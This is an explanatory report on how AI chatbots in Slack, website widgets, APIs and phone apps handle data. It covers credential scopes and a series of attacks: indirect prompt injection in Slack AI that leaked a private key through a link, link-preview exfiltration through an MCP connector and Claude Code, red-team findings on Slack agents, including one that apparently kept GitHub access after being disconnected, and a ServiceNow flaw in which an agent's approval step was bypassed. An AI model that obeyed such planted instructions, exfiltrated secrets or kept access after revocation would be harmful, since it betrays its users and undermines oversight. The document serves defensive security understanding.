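# AI chatbots in Slack, websites, APIs and apps: where the data goes and how each channel is attacked

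## How a chatbot handles a message in each channel

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language by passing them to a large language model, a system trained to continue text. Companies offer chatbots to their staff and customers through channels, the places where people or programs reach the chatbot. A channel can be a workplace chat service such as Slack, a public website, a phone or desktop app, or an API. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, which here is usually a language model that a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own servers.

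The channels differ in security, though they look similar to the person asking, because each leaves copies of the conversation with different companies and lets different people add text to the model's input. Following an ordinary question, such as "Where is my order?", through each channel shows both differences.

### The path of a message

In almost every chatbot, a message goes through the same six stages: the user interface, the application server, retrieval and connectors, the model provider, the display of the answer or a tool call, and storage.

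The user interface is whatever the person types into, such as a Slack conversation, a chat window in the corner of a web page (a widget) or a phone app. It sends the text to the application server, which belongs to whoever built the chatbot, either the company itself or a vendor. Most of the decisions that matter for security are made on this server, because it holds the credentials for other systems and composes the text that the model receives. The server may also change the question. Intercom, which sells customer-support chat, says its software first refines the customer's query before the model receives it. Anyone who investigates an incident therefore needs a record of both what the customer typed and what the model received.

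The model has no information about this customer's order, so the server has to fetch it. Retrieval means searching a store of documents and adding the matching passages to the text sent to the model. A connector lets the chatbot read from or write to another service, such as Gmail or Salesforce. Many connectors use an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another without a password. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* describes how a user authorises Slack to search the Google Drive files that user can open. Slack requests only read permission, which the user or an administrator can withdraw.

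The server then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results. The system prompt usually comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions. For example, a shop might tell the assistant to discuss only orders and returns. The server sends the context to the model provider with an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the program calling the API. The key does not identify the person who asked.

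The model returns text, which the application either displays as the answer or acts on as a tool call. A tool call is a request by the model for software to do something, such as look up an order or send an email. The result goes into the context, and the model runs again. Slack's *Developing an agent*, a guide for programmers, describes this as a cycle of receiving input, reasoning, calling tools and rendering output. Answering one question can take several cycles.

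Storage comes last in the list, but every machine along the way can write its own log. Analytics services and backups add more copies. Retention means how long a provider keeps prompts, answers and logs, and for what purposes. Some of this data is stored for security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to log enough to notice an attack in preparation, possibly including the model's full input and output, which would create another complete copy of every conversation.

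### One question, four channels

Suppose an employee has ordered a laptop through the company's purchasing system and asks an assistant in Slack where it is. Slack stores the message like any other. If the assistant is an outside company's app, Slack also sends a copy to that company's server. According to Slack's *The Events API*, an app receives the types of event it has subscribed to and has permission for, and its bot receives them from the chat rooms it belongs to. Messages don't have to be addressed to the bot. In Slack's example, a bot waits for a secret word, and its server also receives the room's other messages.

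To find the order, the app needs to read more than the question, and what it can read depends on its token. According to *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026), Slack developers can choose a bot token, which represents the app itself and keeps working when individual employees leave, or a user token, which lets the app act as one employee and read the conversations that employee can see. The bot is a kind of service account, which belongs to a program and often has wider permissions than any one user.

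A short question to a Slack chatbot can send many of a user's colleagues' messages to a company outside Slack. The full code example in Slack's developer guide requests up to twenty search results from public and private rooms, adds up to a hundred replies from the thread around the best match, and sends all of this with the question to an OpenAI model. The app then posts the answer as a Slack message. The app maker and the model provider may keep data for different lengths of time. According to Slack's *Data retention policy* entry for Seismic, a sales app, the model stores no data after processing, but the app's own data stays indefinitely unless a customer's administrator asks for deletion or the contract ends.

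Slack's built-in AI features, by contrast, use models made by other companies but run them within Slack's own cloud infrastructure, so the models' makers never receive the messages. Slack limits each answer to material that the person asking could already open. It does not store search answers, but it keeps recaps, which are digests of missed conversations, for 90 days.

On a website, a customer types a question into a chat widget, and the first copies are in the customer's browser. The widget from Zendesk, another support-software company, uses cookies and two forms of browser storage. An older version kept the visitor's ID for authentication in a cookie that lasted 365 days. For logged-in customers, the site passes the widget a signed token that confirms their identity. Zendesk advises against tokens that never expire, because a stolen one would keep working. One way to steal tokens or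 cookies is cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in a victim's browser as if it came from a trusted site. That code can often read what the site has stored in the browser.

The question travels from the browser to either the website's own server or a chat vendor's, and then to the model provider. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) found both routes among 17 chatbot plugins. Vendors negotiate their own terms with the provider. Intercom has its AI suppliers delete inputs and outputs after delivering the answer, although the text may still pass through a supplier's automatic safety checks.

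The conversation leaves other records after the chatbot answers. When a chat in the older Zendesk widget ends, Zendesk adds the transcript to a support ticket and links it to the customer with the matching email address. Zendesk's sample code also sends an analytics service one event per message, with the conversation's ID and the sender's role. The sample omits the message text, but a developer could easily add it.

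A direct API call involves the fewest parties. A developer's program sends the question and the order record straight to the provider and receives the answer, but copies remain. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days and stores each response from its main answer-generating interface for at least 30 days. Conversations and files that a developer saves on OpenAI's servers stay there until someone deletes them. If the model uses a tool on another company's server, that company's rules apply to the data it receives. The provider also has suppliers, and OpenAI lists a content moderation platform and a user sign-in service among its own.

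A phone app usually puts the maker's server between the user and the provider. The maker keeps its API key on that server because anyone can take apart a downloaded app and read a key inside it. The provider therefore receives an ordinary API call from the app maker, which creates the same copies as above. The phone and its backups may also hold the conversation. The largest store is normally the app maker's database, which contains all users' conversations.

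| Channel | Copy | Who holds it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, outside app | Question, answer and surrounding thread | Slack, on the employer's behalf | Employee's login; the app's bot token; a member's user token |
| | Messages delivered to the app, search results, logs and backups | App maker and its cloud host | App maker's server or database login |
| | Order record | Operator of the purchasing system | Employee's login; the app's OAuth token or service account |
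| | Context and answer | Model provider | App maker's API key for stored responses; provider's internal access for abuse logs |
| Slack, built-in AI | Question typed as a message; recaps, but no search answers | Slack | Employee's login |
| Website widget | Visitor ID and session data | Visitor's browser | Access to the device; code running in the page |
| | Chat history, logs and backups | Website owner or chat vendor | Visitor's cookie or signed token for one chat; dashboard or server login for all |
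| | Website text prepared for retrieval | Website owner, vendor or a search-store company | API key for the store |
| | Context and answer, if the provider keeps them | Model provider | Owner's or vendor's API key; provider's internal access |
| | Transcript in a support ticket | Support platform | Support worker's login; OAuth token of a connected service |
| | Message events | Analytics company | Analytics account login |
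| Direct API call | Request and answer in the program's own logs and backups | Developer's company | Server login |
| | Stored responses, conversations and files | Model provider | API key |
| | Abuse-monitoring log | Model provider | Provider's internal access |
| | Data sent to an outside tool | Operator of the tool | Operator's own logins; any token issued for the tool |
| Phone app | Conversation on the phone and in its backup | User and backup service | Phone passcode; backup account login |
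| | Full history, logs and backups | App maker and its cloud host | User's login for one history; database credential for all |
| | Context and answer | Model provider | App maker's API key; provider's internal access |

The credentials in the last column differ in how much access they give. A person's login opens roughly what that person could already see, while a program's credential may open the conversations of every customer or every employee in the rooms where the bot is present. An attacker who obtains a program's credential can use it without typing a password or deceiving the chatbot.

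### Instructions and data

The other way to attack a chatbot is to deceive it. In a direct prompt injection, a user's input makes the model act against the developer's instructions, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as a review or a Slack message, change what it does. The user may then be the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

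SQL, the language programs use to query databases, had a similar problem. For years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database run them. The lasting fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never become a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", likewise writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the application joins all the text together before the model receives it, wherever the text came from.

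Each message has a role (system, assistant, user or tool) that indicates how much authority it has. Providers train their models to prioritize instructions by role. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command, which puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The model should use text from a tool, such as a web page, as information and not follow instructions in it.

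This training has some effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, hid a plain command in a web page, telling the model to upload a secret file. Most of the models they tried obeyed at most 2 percent of the time, and the weakest obeyed 26 percent of the time. But the researchers doubt that the models resisted because they recognised where the text came from. To test this, they wrapped identical passages in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave four models text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output. The classifier still rated it 76 to 88 percent likely to be user text, and never more than 20 percent likely to be tool output.

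The misreading made attacks more likely to succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model send out a file, Ye and colleagues recorded a success rate of 2 percent where the planted command registered least as user text and 70 percent where it registered most. They probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the exact percentages may not apply to those systems. David C expects that the weakness may never go away completely, while Ye and colleagues leave open whether better design and training could give models a firm internal boundary between roles.

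Role labels can protect a chatbot only if the application applies them correctly. In controlled tests, Kaya and colleagues could make website chatbots carry out unrelated tasks in 25 to 100 percent of cases when the software had broken the role boundaries, and in 0 to 25 percent when it had kept them. The mistake is easy to make. Slack's example for developers puts the employee's question and the colleagues' messages into one undivided text, without role labels. A sample in Slack's guide to its Events API does use roles. When someone marks a message with a robot emoji, the code sends that message to a model as the user's. If someone else wrote the message, the model receives the writer's words with the authority of the person who added the emoji. Both are short teaching samples, and a finished product might well do better, but developers often start from samples like these.

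This makes the chatbot what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with broad permissions that someone without them can manipulate. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers should assume that the manipulation will sometimes succeed. The harm then depends on the permissions. An assistant with a service account for the whole order system can leak every order, so limiting its access to one customer's order limits the leak to that order.

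### When an answer becomes input

Text that a chatbot generates can become part of its later input. In the simplest case, the application sends the chatbot's earlier answers in a conversation back to the model with each new question. In Slack, an assistant's answer is a message like any other, so a later search can find it. An automated workflow can also summarise a Slack room and save the summary in a canvas, Slack's form of shared document, where it stays for as long as the employer's retention settings allow. Slack's *Privacy Principles* list canvases among the sources for AI search answers. If the summary gives the wrong delivery date for the laptop, the assistant may later retrieve that date from the canvas. The assistant could also retrieve an instruction planted in the original messages if the summary repeated it, and the instruction would then appear under the name of the workflow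 or the assistant.

Something similar can happen with support records. If a support worker asks another assistant to summarise a ticket that contains a chatbot transcript, everything the customer wrote or induced the first chatbot to write enters the new assistant's context. That assistant may have access to refunds and account details that the website's chatbot never had.

Some chatbots also let a user publish a conversation at a web address. Anyone with the link can read the chatbot's answer and may trust it because it appears on the chatbot company's own site. A second chatbot that opens the link receives the answer as a web page. If a search engine indexes the page, people and chatbots without the link can find the answer through search. At each stage, the text loses some information about who first wrote it.

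### Three questions for every case

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for this kind of risk in any channel. A chatbot that is exposed to untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside is vulnerable to exfiltration, the movement of data to a place the attacker can read.

In the shop's widget, the people who can put text into the chatbot's context include the customer, anyone whose product review the chatbot retrieves, and anyone whose email ends up in the support record. In Slack, they include every colleague who can post where the assistant searches. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed in 2024 that one search could bring a private message and a stranger's public message into the same context.

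What a chatbot can reach depends more on its credentials than on its system prompt. The model may not follow a prompt that tells it to discuss only the current customer's order, but a token that grants access only to that order keeps it from retrieving others.

Data can get out in an obvious way, such as an email, but Willison points to less visible ones. When an answer contains an image, the browser fetches it from a web address, and an attacker who controls that address can have the model add private data to the address. A link works the same way once somebody clicks on it. A tool that can send a request to any website can also send data out.

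Private data is exposed if an attacker can supply text to the chatbot, the chatbot can reach the data, and there is a way to send it out, but this is not evidence that anyone took it. The questions also cover thefts in which nobody manipulates a model. Someone who has a stolen OAuth token or finds a database without a password doesn't need to supply any text. The token or the open database determines what that person can reach, and the data leaves in the reply to an ordinary request.

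## Slack AI: secrets drawn from private channels

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated that Slack's own AI search could leak a secret from a private conversation to someone who had no access to it. The feature, which Slack then sold as an add-on called Slack AI, answers questions from the messages in a workspace, the Slack site that a company's employees share. Every member of a workspace can read its public chat rooms, which Slack calls channels, but only the people in a private channel can read its messages.

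### From a private note to an outside server

The victim in the demonstration had saved an API key as a note to themselves in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but couldn't open that channel.

The attacker created a public channel, invited nobody, and posted a message there. The message mentioned the key by name, so a search for the key would find the message. It also instructed the model to answer with an error message and a link for logging in again. The link pointed to the attacker's website, and its address contained a placeholder word for the model to replace with the real key. The attacker didn't need to know the key, because the victim's search would supply it.

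When the victim later asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the private note and the attacker's message and put them into the same context. The model followed the attacker's instruction and displayed the error message and the link, whose address contained the key. When the victim clicked the link, the browser requested that address from the attacker's server, and the attacker could read the key in the server's log.

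When PromptArmor published its findings, Willison pointed out that the key was only an example and that a planted message could put all kinds of private details into a link. PromptArmor suspected that an attacker wouldn't have to name the right secret, because the search for one key also returned other messages about keys.

Slack AI searched a room the victim had never joined because Slack treats public rooms as open to the whole workspace. This openness lets a new employee find a decision that another team made months earlier. Slack AI's permission check let both messages through because the victim could read both. The check did not account for who had written a message, or whether the writer should be able to influence an answer about private data. A public room with one member is also easy to overlook, because colleagues would see it only if they searched for it and large workspaces have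 too many rooms for anyone to track.

Little in the answer would have helped the victim notice the attack. Slack AI's answers include links to the messages it used, but here the only link led to the victim's own note. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results either. PromptArmor did not establish why the citation was missing. In another test Slack AI did cite the attacker's room, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random. The model may have generated the citations along with the rest of the answer, which would fit both results.

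The test with the correct citation was a phishing attack, and its link contained no secret. The planted message was about a particular person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI to summarize that person's messages, it displayed the attacker's link with the same invitation to log in again. A fake login page at that address could have collected a password.

### Slack's response

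PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. The next day Slack asked for more information, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. Slack asked another question on 16 August, and PromptArmor answered the same day. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which every member can search without joining, and called this "intended behavior."

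Slack's reply accurately described how search worked, but PromptArmor had complained that a public message could control what the model did with a private one. Willison concluded from the reply that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that a malicious user with an account in the workspace could phish colleagues for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". PromptArmor had shown that the data was reachable, but Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and nobody has reported a theft by this route. Slack did not explain the patch, so customers couldn't tell whether it had changed how Slack AI handled links, cited messages or combined public and private messages.

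### An account and a click

The attack worked only in limited circumstances. The attacker needed an account, the victim had to ask about the right subject, the model had to follow the planted instructions, and the victim had to click the link. SC Media, a security news site, noted that the attacker also risked discovery because any colleague could read the planted message.

But an account is not hard to get in a company with thousands of employees, any of whom could turn dishonest or lose a password. PromptArmor pointed to earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter. Before Slack AI, someone with an ordinary employee's account could read only public channels and that employee's private ones. With Slack AI, they could also get data from the private channels of any colleague who asked the right question and clicked the link in the answer. The colleague was more likely to click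 than with a phishing email, because they had requested the answer from their employer's own software. Opening the page was enough to deliver the key.

On 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents as well. This might have let an outsider attack without an account. The outsider could hide an instruction in a PDF, for example as white text on a white page, and wait for an employee to download the file and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and did not try this, but thought the attack highly likely to work. SC Media asked Salesforce, which owns Slack, about the possibility and received no answer on that point.

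The expectation was reasonable, because text from a file enters the context just as message text does. The outsider would still have had less control than a colleague, since an employee had to upload the file and a search had to retrieve the hidden passage together with something worth stealing. Slack patched the product six days after the change, so the untested attack may have worked only briefly or not at all. Slack still includes files in AI search by default, but administrators can restrict this.

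### Previews that remove the click

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers normally fetch the page to show its title and a picture, a process developers call unfurling. This sends the website the same kind of request as a click, before anyone clicks. If a chatbot posts a link with a secret in its address, the preview alone can send the secret to the website. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, described this risk on the day of Slack's statement. He credited the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had noted that an app can turn off previews for the messages it posts.

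A widely used Slack connector from Anthropic left link previews on. The connector is an MCP server, a program that lets AI assistants read and post in Slack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for linking assistants to other services. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two attacks on it. In one, a user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, to summarise a document and post the summary in Slack. The document contained an instruction to take the latest message from a different channel and add it to a link in the post. Claude posted the link in a private channel, and when Slack fetched the preview, it sent the message to the researcher's web server.

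The other attack used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A source file contained instructions in invisible characters that the model could read. Claude Code took secrets from a settings file on the developer's computer and posted them to Slack in a link. When the link was to an image, more than one of Slack's preview programs fetched it, so the data leaked several times.

A company could restrict Anthropic's connector to posting in a single private room, but with link previews on, the connector could still send data to any website. Many assistants ask for approval before they use a tool, but users often switch this off for actions that seem harmless, as posting to one private room does.

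Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons, and did not patch it, although people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Embrace The Red found that users could stop the leak by adding two settings that turn off link and media previews. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), the entry in a Spanish public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Embrace The Red had scored it 7.5. Its advisory demonstrates the leak with test data and reports no theft.

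The problem extends beyond one abandoned connector. In 2026 PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can instruct through messaging apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. PromptArmor also set up a website where users could test their agents and see which data a preview had sent. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, among the platforms at risk. OpenClaw users can turn Telegram previews off with one setting. PromptArmor argues that chat services should offer such a setting for individual rooms and that agent makers should use the settings already available. With previews off, a user has to click the link for data to leak, but an agent that still produces the link remains open to the 2024 attack,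 which relied on such a click.

### How Slack data reaches AI now

Slack now says that it protects its own AI features by filtering web addresses to prevent phishing, checking the format of answers and arranging the context to reduce the risk of prompt injection. In a 2026 account of Slackbot, its built-in assistant, Slack also says that every AI action leaves an audit log showing the user, the action and the relevant context. The address filter targets the way the key leaked in 2024, and the log could help an investigator when a citation is missing. Slack's help page doesn't explain how the filter decides which addresses to block.

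Slack keeps its customers' messages from the models' developers by running the models in an isolated part of Amazon's cloud. Amazon acts as what Slack calls a broker, so the developers don't have to give Slack their models either. The model may hold a request in temporary memory but cannot save it to a database or disk. This limits how many companies have a copy of the messages, but it would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, which sent the key out through the victim's browser.

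Slack has different training rules for generative models, which write text, and predictive models, which do things like suggest an emoji. In an older version of its privacy principles, Slack ruled out training generative models on customer data. It now promises not to do so unless the customer opts in. Slack may analyse messages and files to train predictive models unless the customer opts out by email. However, Slack states on a help page that it doesn't use customer data to train the predictive models behind search and summaries.

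The contract is broader than either page. Under supplemental terms dated 27 February (Slack, 2026), customers instruct Salesforce to process their data "to train models for use by the services and features" they have access to. This clause does not distinguish between generative and predictive models. The opt-in promise is in the privacy principles, which the terms only link to.

Outside developers face stricter rules. In its December 2024 developer policy, Slack (2024) prohibited them from using Slack data to train a large language model "under any circumstances". Slack then changed its API terms in May 2025. The change applied to new apps at once and to existing apps from 30 June, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the new terms prohibit bulk export, lasting copies or indexes, and the use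 of the data in large language models. The 2022 terms had no such clauses. Slack offers outside apps a search interface meant for supplying messages to a model, so the ban can't cover every use in language models. In practice, an app may use a model to answer questions from Slack messages but may not train the model on them.

The change hurt companies such as Glean, whose tool searches all of a customer's business software, because they could no longer keep their own long-term indexes of Slack messages. Glean told customers that the terms would hamper their use of their own data, and many in the industry suspected that Salesforce wanted an advantage for its own AI products. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) presents the change as data protection. The commercial motive is plausible, but the change also improves security, because an index at another company is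 one more copy of the messages that an attacker could steal.

Slack also slowed bulk reading of messages. Commercial apps that Slack has not reviewed and listed in its Marketplace may make one request a minute for up to 15 messages, or at most 900 messages an hour. Marketplace apps keep their higher limits, and apps that customers build for internal use are exempt. The National Law Review article warned that customers who had trained their own models on Slack archives would have to redesign them. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that the rules for its search interface apply only to third parties.

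That interface, the Real-time Search API, became generally available in February 2026. An outside app sends a query and receives matching messages and files, which it is not allowed to store or use for training. Slack (2026) replaced a single search permission with separate ones for public rooms, private rooms, group messages and direct messages. An administrator must approve the app, and users must consent before it can search their private conversations.

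The results also depend on where someone asks. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains that a question in a public channel returns only public messages, whatever else the user has permitted. In a private channel, the app can search that channel and all public channels in the workspace. In a channel shared with another company, it can search only that channel. These limits keep an answer from revealing one person's private messages to everyone else in the conversation.

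The search can still mix trusted and untrusted text. It includes public channels that the user has never joined, so a stranger's planted message can enter the same context as a secret from a private channel, as happened in 2024. Whether the secret then leaks depends on the outside app, including how well its model resists the planted instruction and how the app handles links.

Many more apps are now in this position. Along with the search interface, Slack released its own MCP server, which is separate from the one Anthropic abandoned. Slack says outside assistants can use it to search the workspace, read rooms, send messages and create shared documents. At the release in February, Slack (2026) reported more than 50 partners, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, and a 25-fold increase in searches and tool calls since a limited release in October. Some company agents have more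 permissions than the employees who use them. A phone assistant may also read Slack messages from notifications without connecting to Slack.

In August 2026 Slack added Slack Code, which brings programming agents into group conversations. In *Slack Has (of Course) Launched a Vibe Coding Tool*, Wright (2026) describes how an employee can tag an agent such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot when a colleague reports a software bug. The agent opens a new room, brings in the relevant team members and gathers the context it needs. Slack requires a person to approve high-stakes actions, such as merging code into a live product. The attack on Anthropic's connector needed only permission to read one room and post a link in another.

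## Company assistants in Slack and ServiceNow: whose permissions apply

A company assistant that uses data from Jira, a ticket tracker, or GitHub, which stores source code, has to log in to those systems. It can use the permissions of the employee who asked, through a token that the employee granted, or its own permissions, through a service account that an administrator set up for everyone. Slack's own AI search uses the permissions of the person asking, but that didn't stop the 2024 attack on it. Assistants that use a service account are open to a simpler leak, because an employee could get data they don't have permission to see just by asking for it.

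### A Jira project the employee cannot open

Suppose six people at a company use a Jira project called Relocation to plan closing an office. Jira hides the project from everyone else. The IT department then adds a bot to Slack so staff can look up tickets without leaving a conversation. Every department will use the bot, so IT lets the bot's service account read all projects.

An engineer asks the bot to summarise the open tickets in the Relocation project. The bot's server sends Jira a search request with the service account's token. Jira confirms that the service account may read the project and returns the tickets. The bot posts a summary in Slack, where everyone in the conversation can read it. Jira's log shows only that the bot read some tickets. To find out who asked for them, an investigator would have to compare the log's timestamps with the messages in Slack.

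The engineer didn't need prompt injection. The model answered the question correctly, and Jira applied its rules to the bot's account, the only one visible to it. The bot was still a confused deputy because it used its broad permissions for someone who lacked them.

With the engineer's own token, Jira would have checked the engineer's permissions and returned nothing. Slack's apps for Jira, GitHub and Asana work this way, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). The IT department could also keep the service account and have the bot's server check the engineer's permissions before each request. The server would then need to know which Jira account belongs to which Slack user, and an error there would give one person another's access. (Chatbots for the public have a harder version of this problem, since a customer may have no login to match.)

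An assistant that acts as the user can be attacked through the text it reads. If an administrator asks it to summarise a stranger's ticket, any instruction in that ticket reaches a model that can use the administrator's permissions. The user's data is therefore at risk from people who can write something the assistant will read, whereas with a service account the risk comes from people who can ask the assistant questions.

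### The case for a shared account

Anthropic chose service accounts for Claude Tag, a Slack assistant it released in June 2026. Anyone in a Slack channel can tag Claude and give it work, which may take hours or days. In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Noah Zweben argues that a user's permissions don't suit this kind of work because the agent may act on a schedule, long after the person who asked has logged off. He adds that if three engineers and a product manager are tracking down a bug together, no single person's permissions are always the right ones.

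Administrators therefore grant access to a channel, and everyone in it can use that access through Claude. Zweben acknowledges that a member who can't open a code repository can have Claude read it, if the administrator has granted the channel that repository. The result is the same as in the Jira leak, except that here it is deliberate policy. Administrators can avoid it by giving each channel only what its least-privileged member may see. But in a large channel that could leave the assistant with little to work on, and Zweben writes that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start. In its setup instructions, Anthropic warns administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels, because anyone can join a public channel in most workspaces.

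A shared account does have security advantages. An administrator can end the assistant's access everywhere by revoking one identity, and each connected system logs the assistant's actions under one name. Anthropic also argues that a shared channel can't expose anyone's private documents because it involves no personal credentials, but that depends on the setup. Tenable found that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the credential of the administrator who connected it. If the administrator connected their everyday account instead of one created for the assistant, the assistant might expose their files in the channel.

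Claude Tag does act as the user in one-to-one messages. For shared channels, Anthropic plans an optional second check that lets Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the asking user's permissions allow it. This check would have kept the engineer out of Relocation. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, already puts the agent's and the user's identities into one credential for some of its agents. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a token that belongs to a service account but also carries the ID of the person who started the job.

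### A month of tests on two Slack agents

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes what can go wrong with such assistants in daily use. Beede, who works at Life360, the maker of a location-sharing app, presented the results as a poster at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, on 8 August 2026. The results come from a month-long red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attacked two agents in production: Saturday, which helped staff with IT and security, and DevBot, which helped developers. Agents of this type connect Slack to email, Jira, GitHub, Zoom and internal knowledge stores.

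The first finding matches the Jira example, except that it involved actions. The agents acted through service accounts with too many permissions instead of using the permissions of the person asking, so someone could have an agent change things they couldn't change themselves.

The testers also found that an agent in Slack threads with several participants leaked Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. This could happen if the software picks the wrong person's token, or if mail it fetched for one person is still in the context when the next person asks. Beede's abstract doesn't distinguish between these causes. A developer can fix the first in ordinary code by tying each request to its sender, but the second requires a rule about which private data may enter a shared conversation.

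Claude Tag has safeguards against both. According to Anthropic, Claude uses an employee's personal connectors in a channel only for that employee's task and only after the employee agrees. Requests from other people in the thread run with the channel's access. Claude should also treat other people's posts as information, not instructions, but this safeguard relies on the model's training.

Beede's third finding is that an agent could still access GitHub after a user had explicitly disconnected it. The agent may have kept a working token or switched to another account. Some delay is normal, and Anthropic tells administrators that running sessions may keep a revoked credential for a short time. Beede doesn't give a duration, but describes the problem as a bypass of revocation, which suggests more than a brief delay.

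Prompt injection also made the agents misuse their tools, and in one result an agent disclosed part of a service account's credentials, which the model or its tools must have been able to read. Claude Tag keeps credentials out of the environment where the model works, and a separate program adds them to each outgoing request. The model therefore can't reveal them, but an attacker may still get it to make requests that use them.

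In the last finding, the testers tricked an agent into posting a complete phishing message in a Slack channel that all staff could read. Employees would have seen it under the name of their company's assistant. A company could prevent this by denying the agent permission to post there, or by requiring a person to approve such posts.

The abstract lists no fixes or repeat tests, and it omits the number of attempts, the success rates and the models involved. Those omissions matter little for the service accounts, because a missing permission check is missing on every attempt, but they matter more for the prompt injections, because an attack that works once in two hundred tries is easier to notice than one that works at once. Beede calls the failures systemic, but two agents are too few to show how common such failures are elsewhere. The leaks happened in an authorised test, and the abstract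 reports no theft by an outsider.

### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal business. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows workflows that developers wrote in advance, such as resetting a password. The Virtual Agent API lets employees use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow therefore has to verify that a message comes from a genuine chat integration, and then work out which employee sent it.

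In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were weak in a group of integrations that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Each integration identified itself with a fixed secret, like a password, and ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer where these integrations were active.

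An attacker who had only the secret was still an unidentified visitor. But ServiceNow then linked the visitor to an employee's account by email address, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. An attacker who also knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

This would have done limited harm with the older chatbot. An attacker could have sent the support staff a request in the administrator's name, but couldn't have read the replies, which went to a preset address. The AI agents made the flaw far more serious. Outside agents could start ServiceNow's own agents through a separate interface that required a login. Costello discovered that this interface only converted each request into the Virtual Agent format and put it in the same queue, so an attacker could skip the login by sending a request in that format directly. This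 worked even if the agent wasn't available in a chat, as long as it was active and the impersonated user was allowed to run it.

For the demonstration, Costello chose an example agent that ServiceNow had installed for all customers of the AI product and that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, he instructed it to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. The agent stopped before each step to request confirmation. Costello couldn't see these requests, but he knew roughly when they would come, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval. He then set the new user's password through the ordinary password reset page and logged in with full control of the system.

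Human approval is a common safeguard for AI agents, but it failed here because the approval came through the same unverified conversation as the instruction. A confirmation request on the real administrator's phone would have exposed the attack. AppOmni argues that requiring staff to log in through the company's central sign-on service would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins or to build a new interface that needed no login.

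AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent, and emailed its customers the same day. The public notice followed on 12 January 2026. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow wrote that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do anything that person was allowed to do. ServiceNow also assigned the severity score of 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists that score but no assessment by NIST.

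Some cloud customers may need to act, although AppOmni told them they needn't. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, but the notice mentions separate updates for hosted customers with unusual configurations. The fix is in versions 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and versions 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The demonstration showed that an attacker could have reached customers' data, but nobody has reported a theft.

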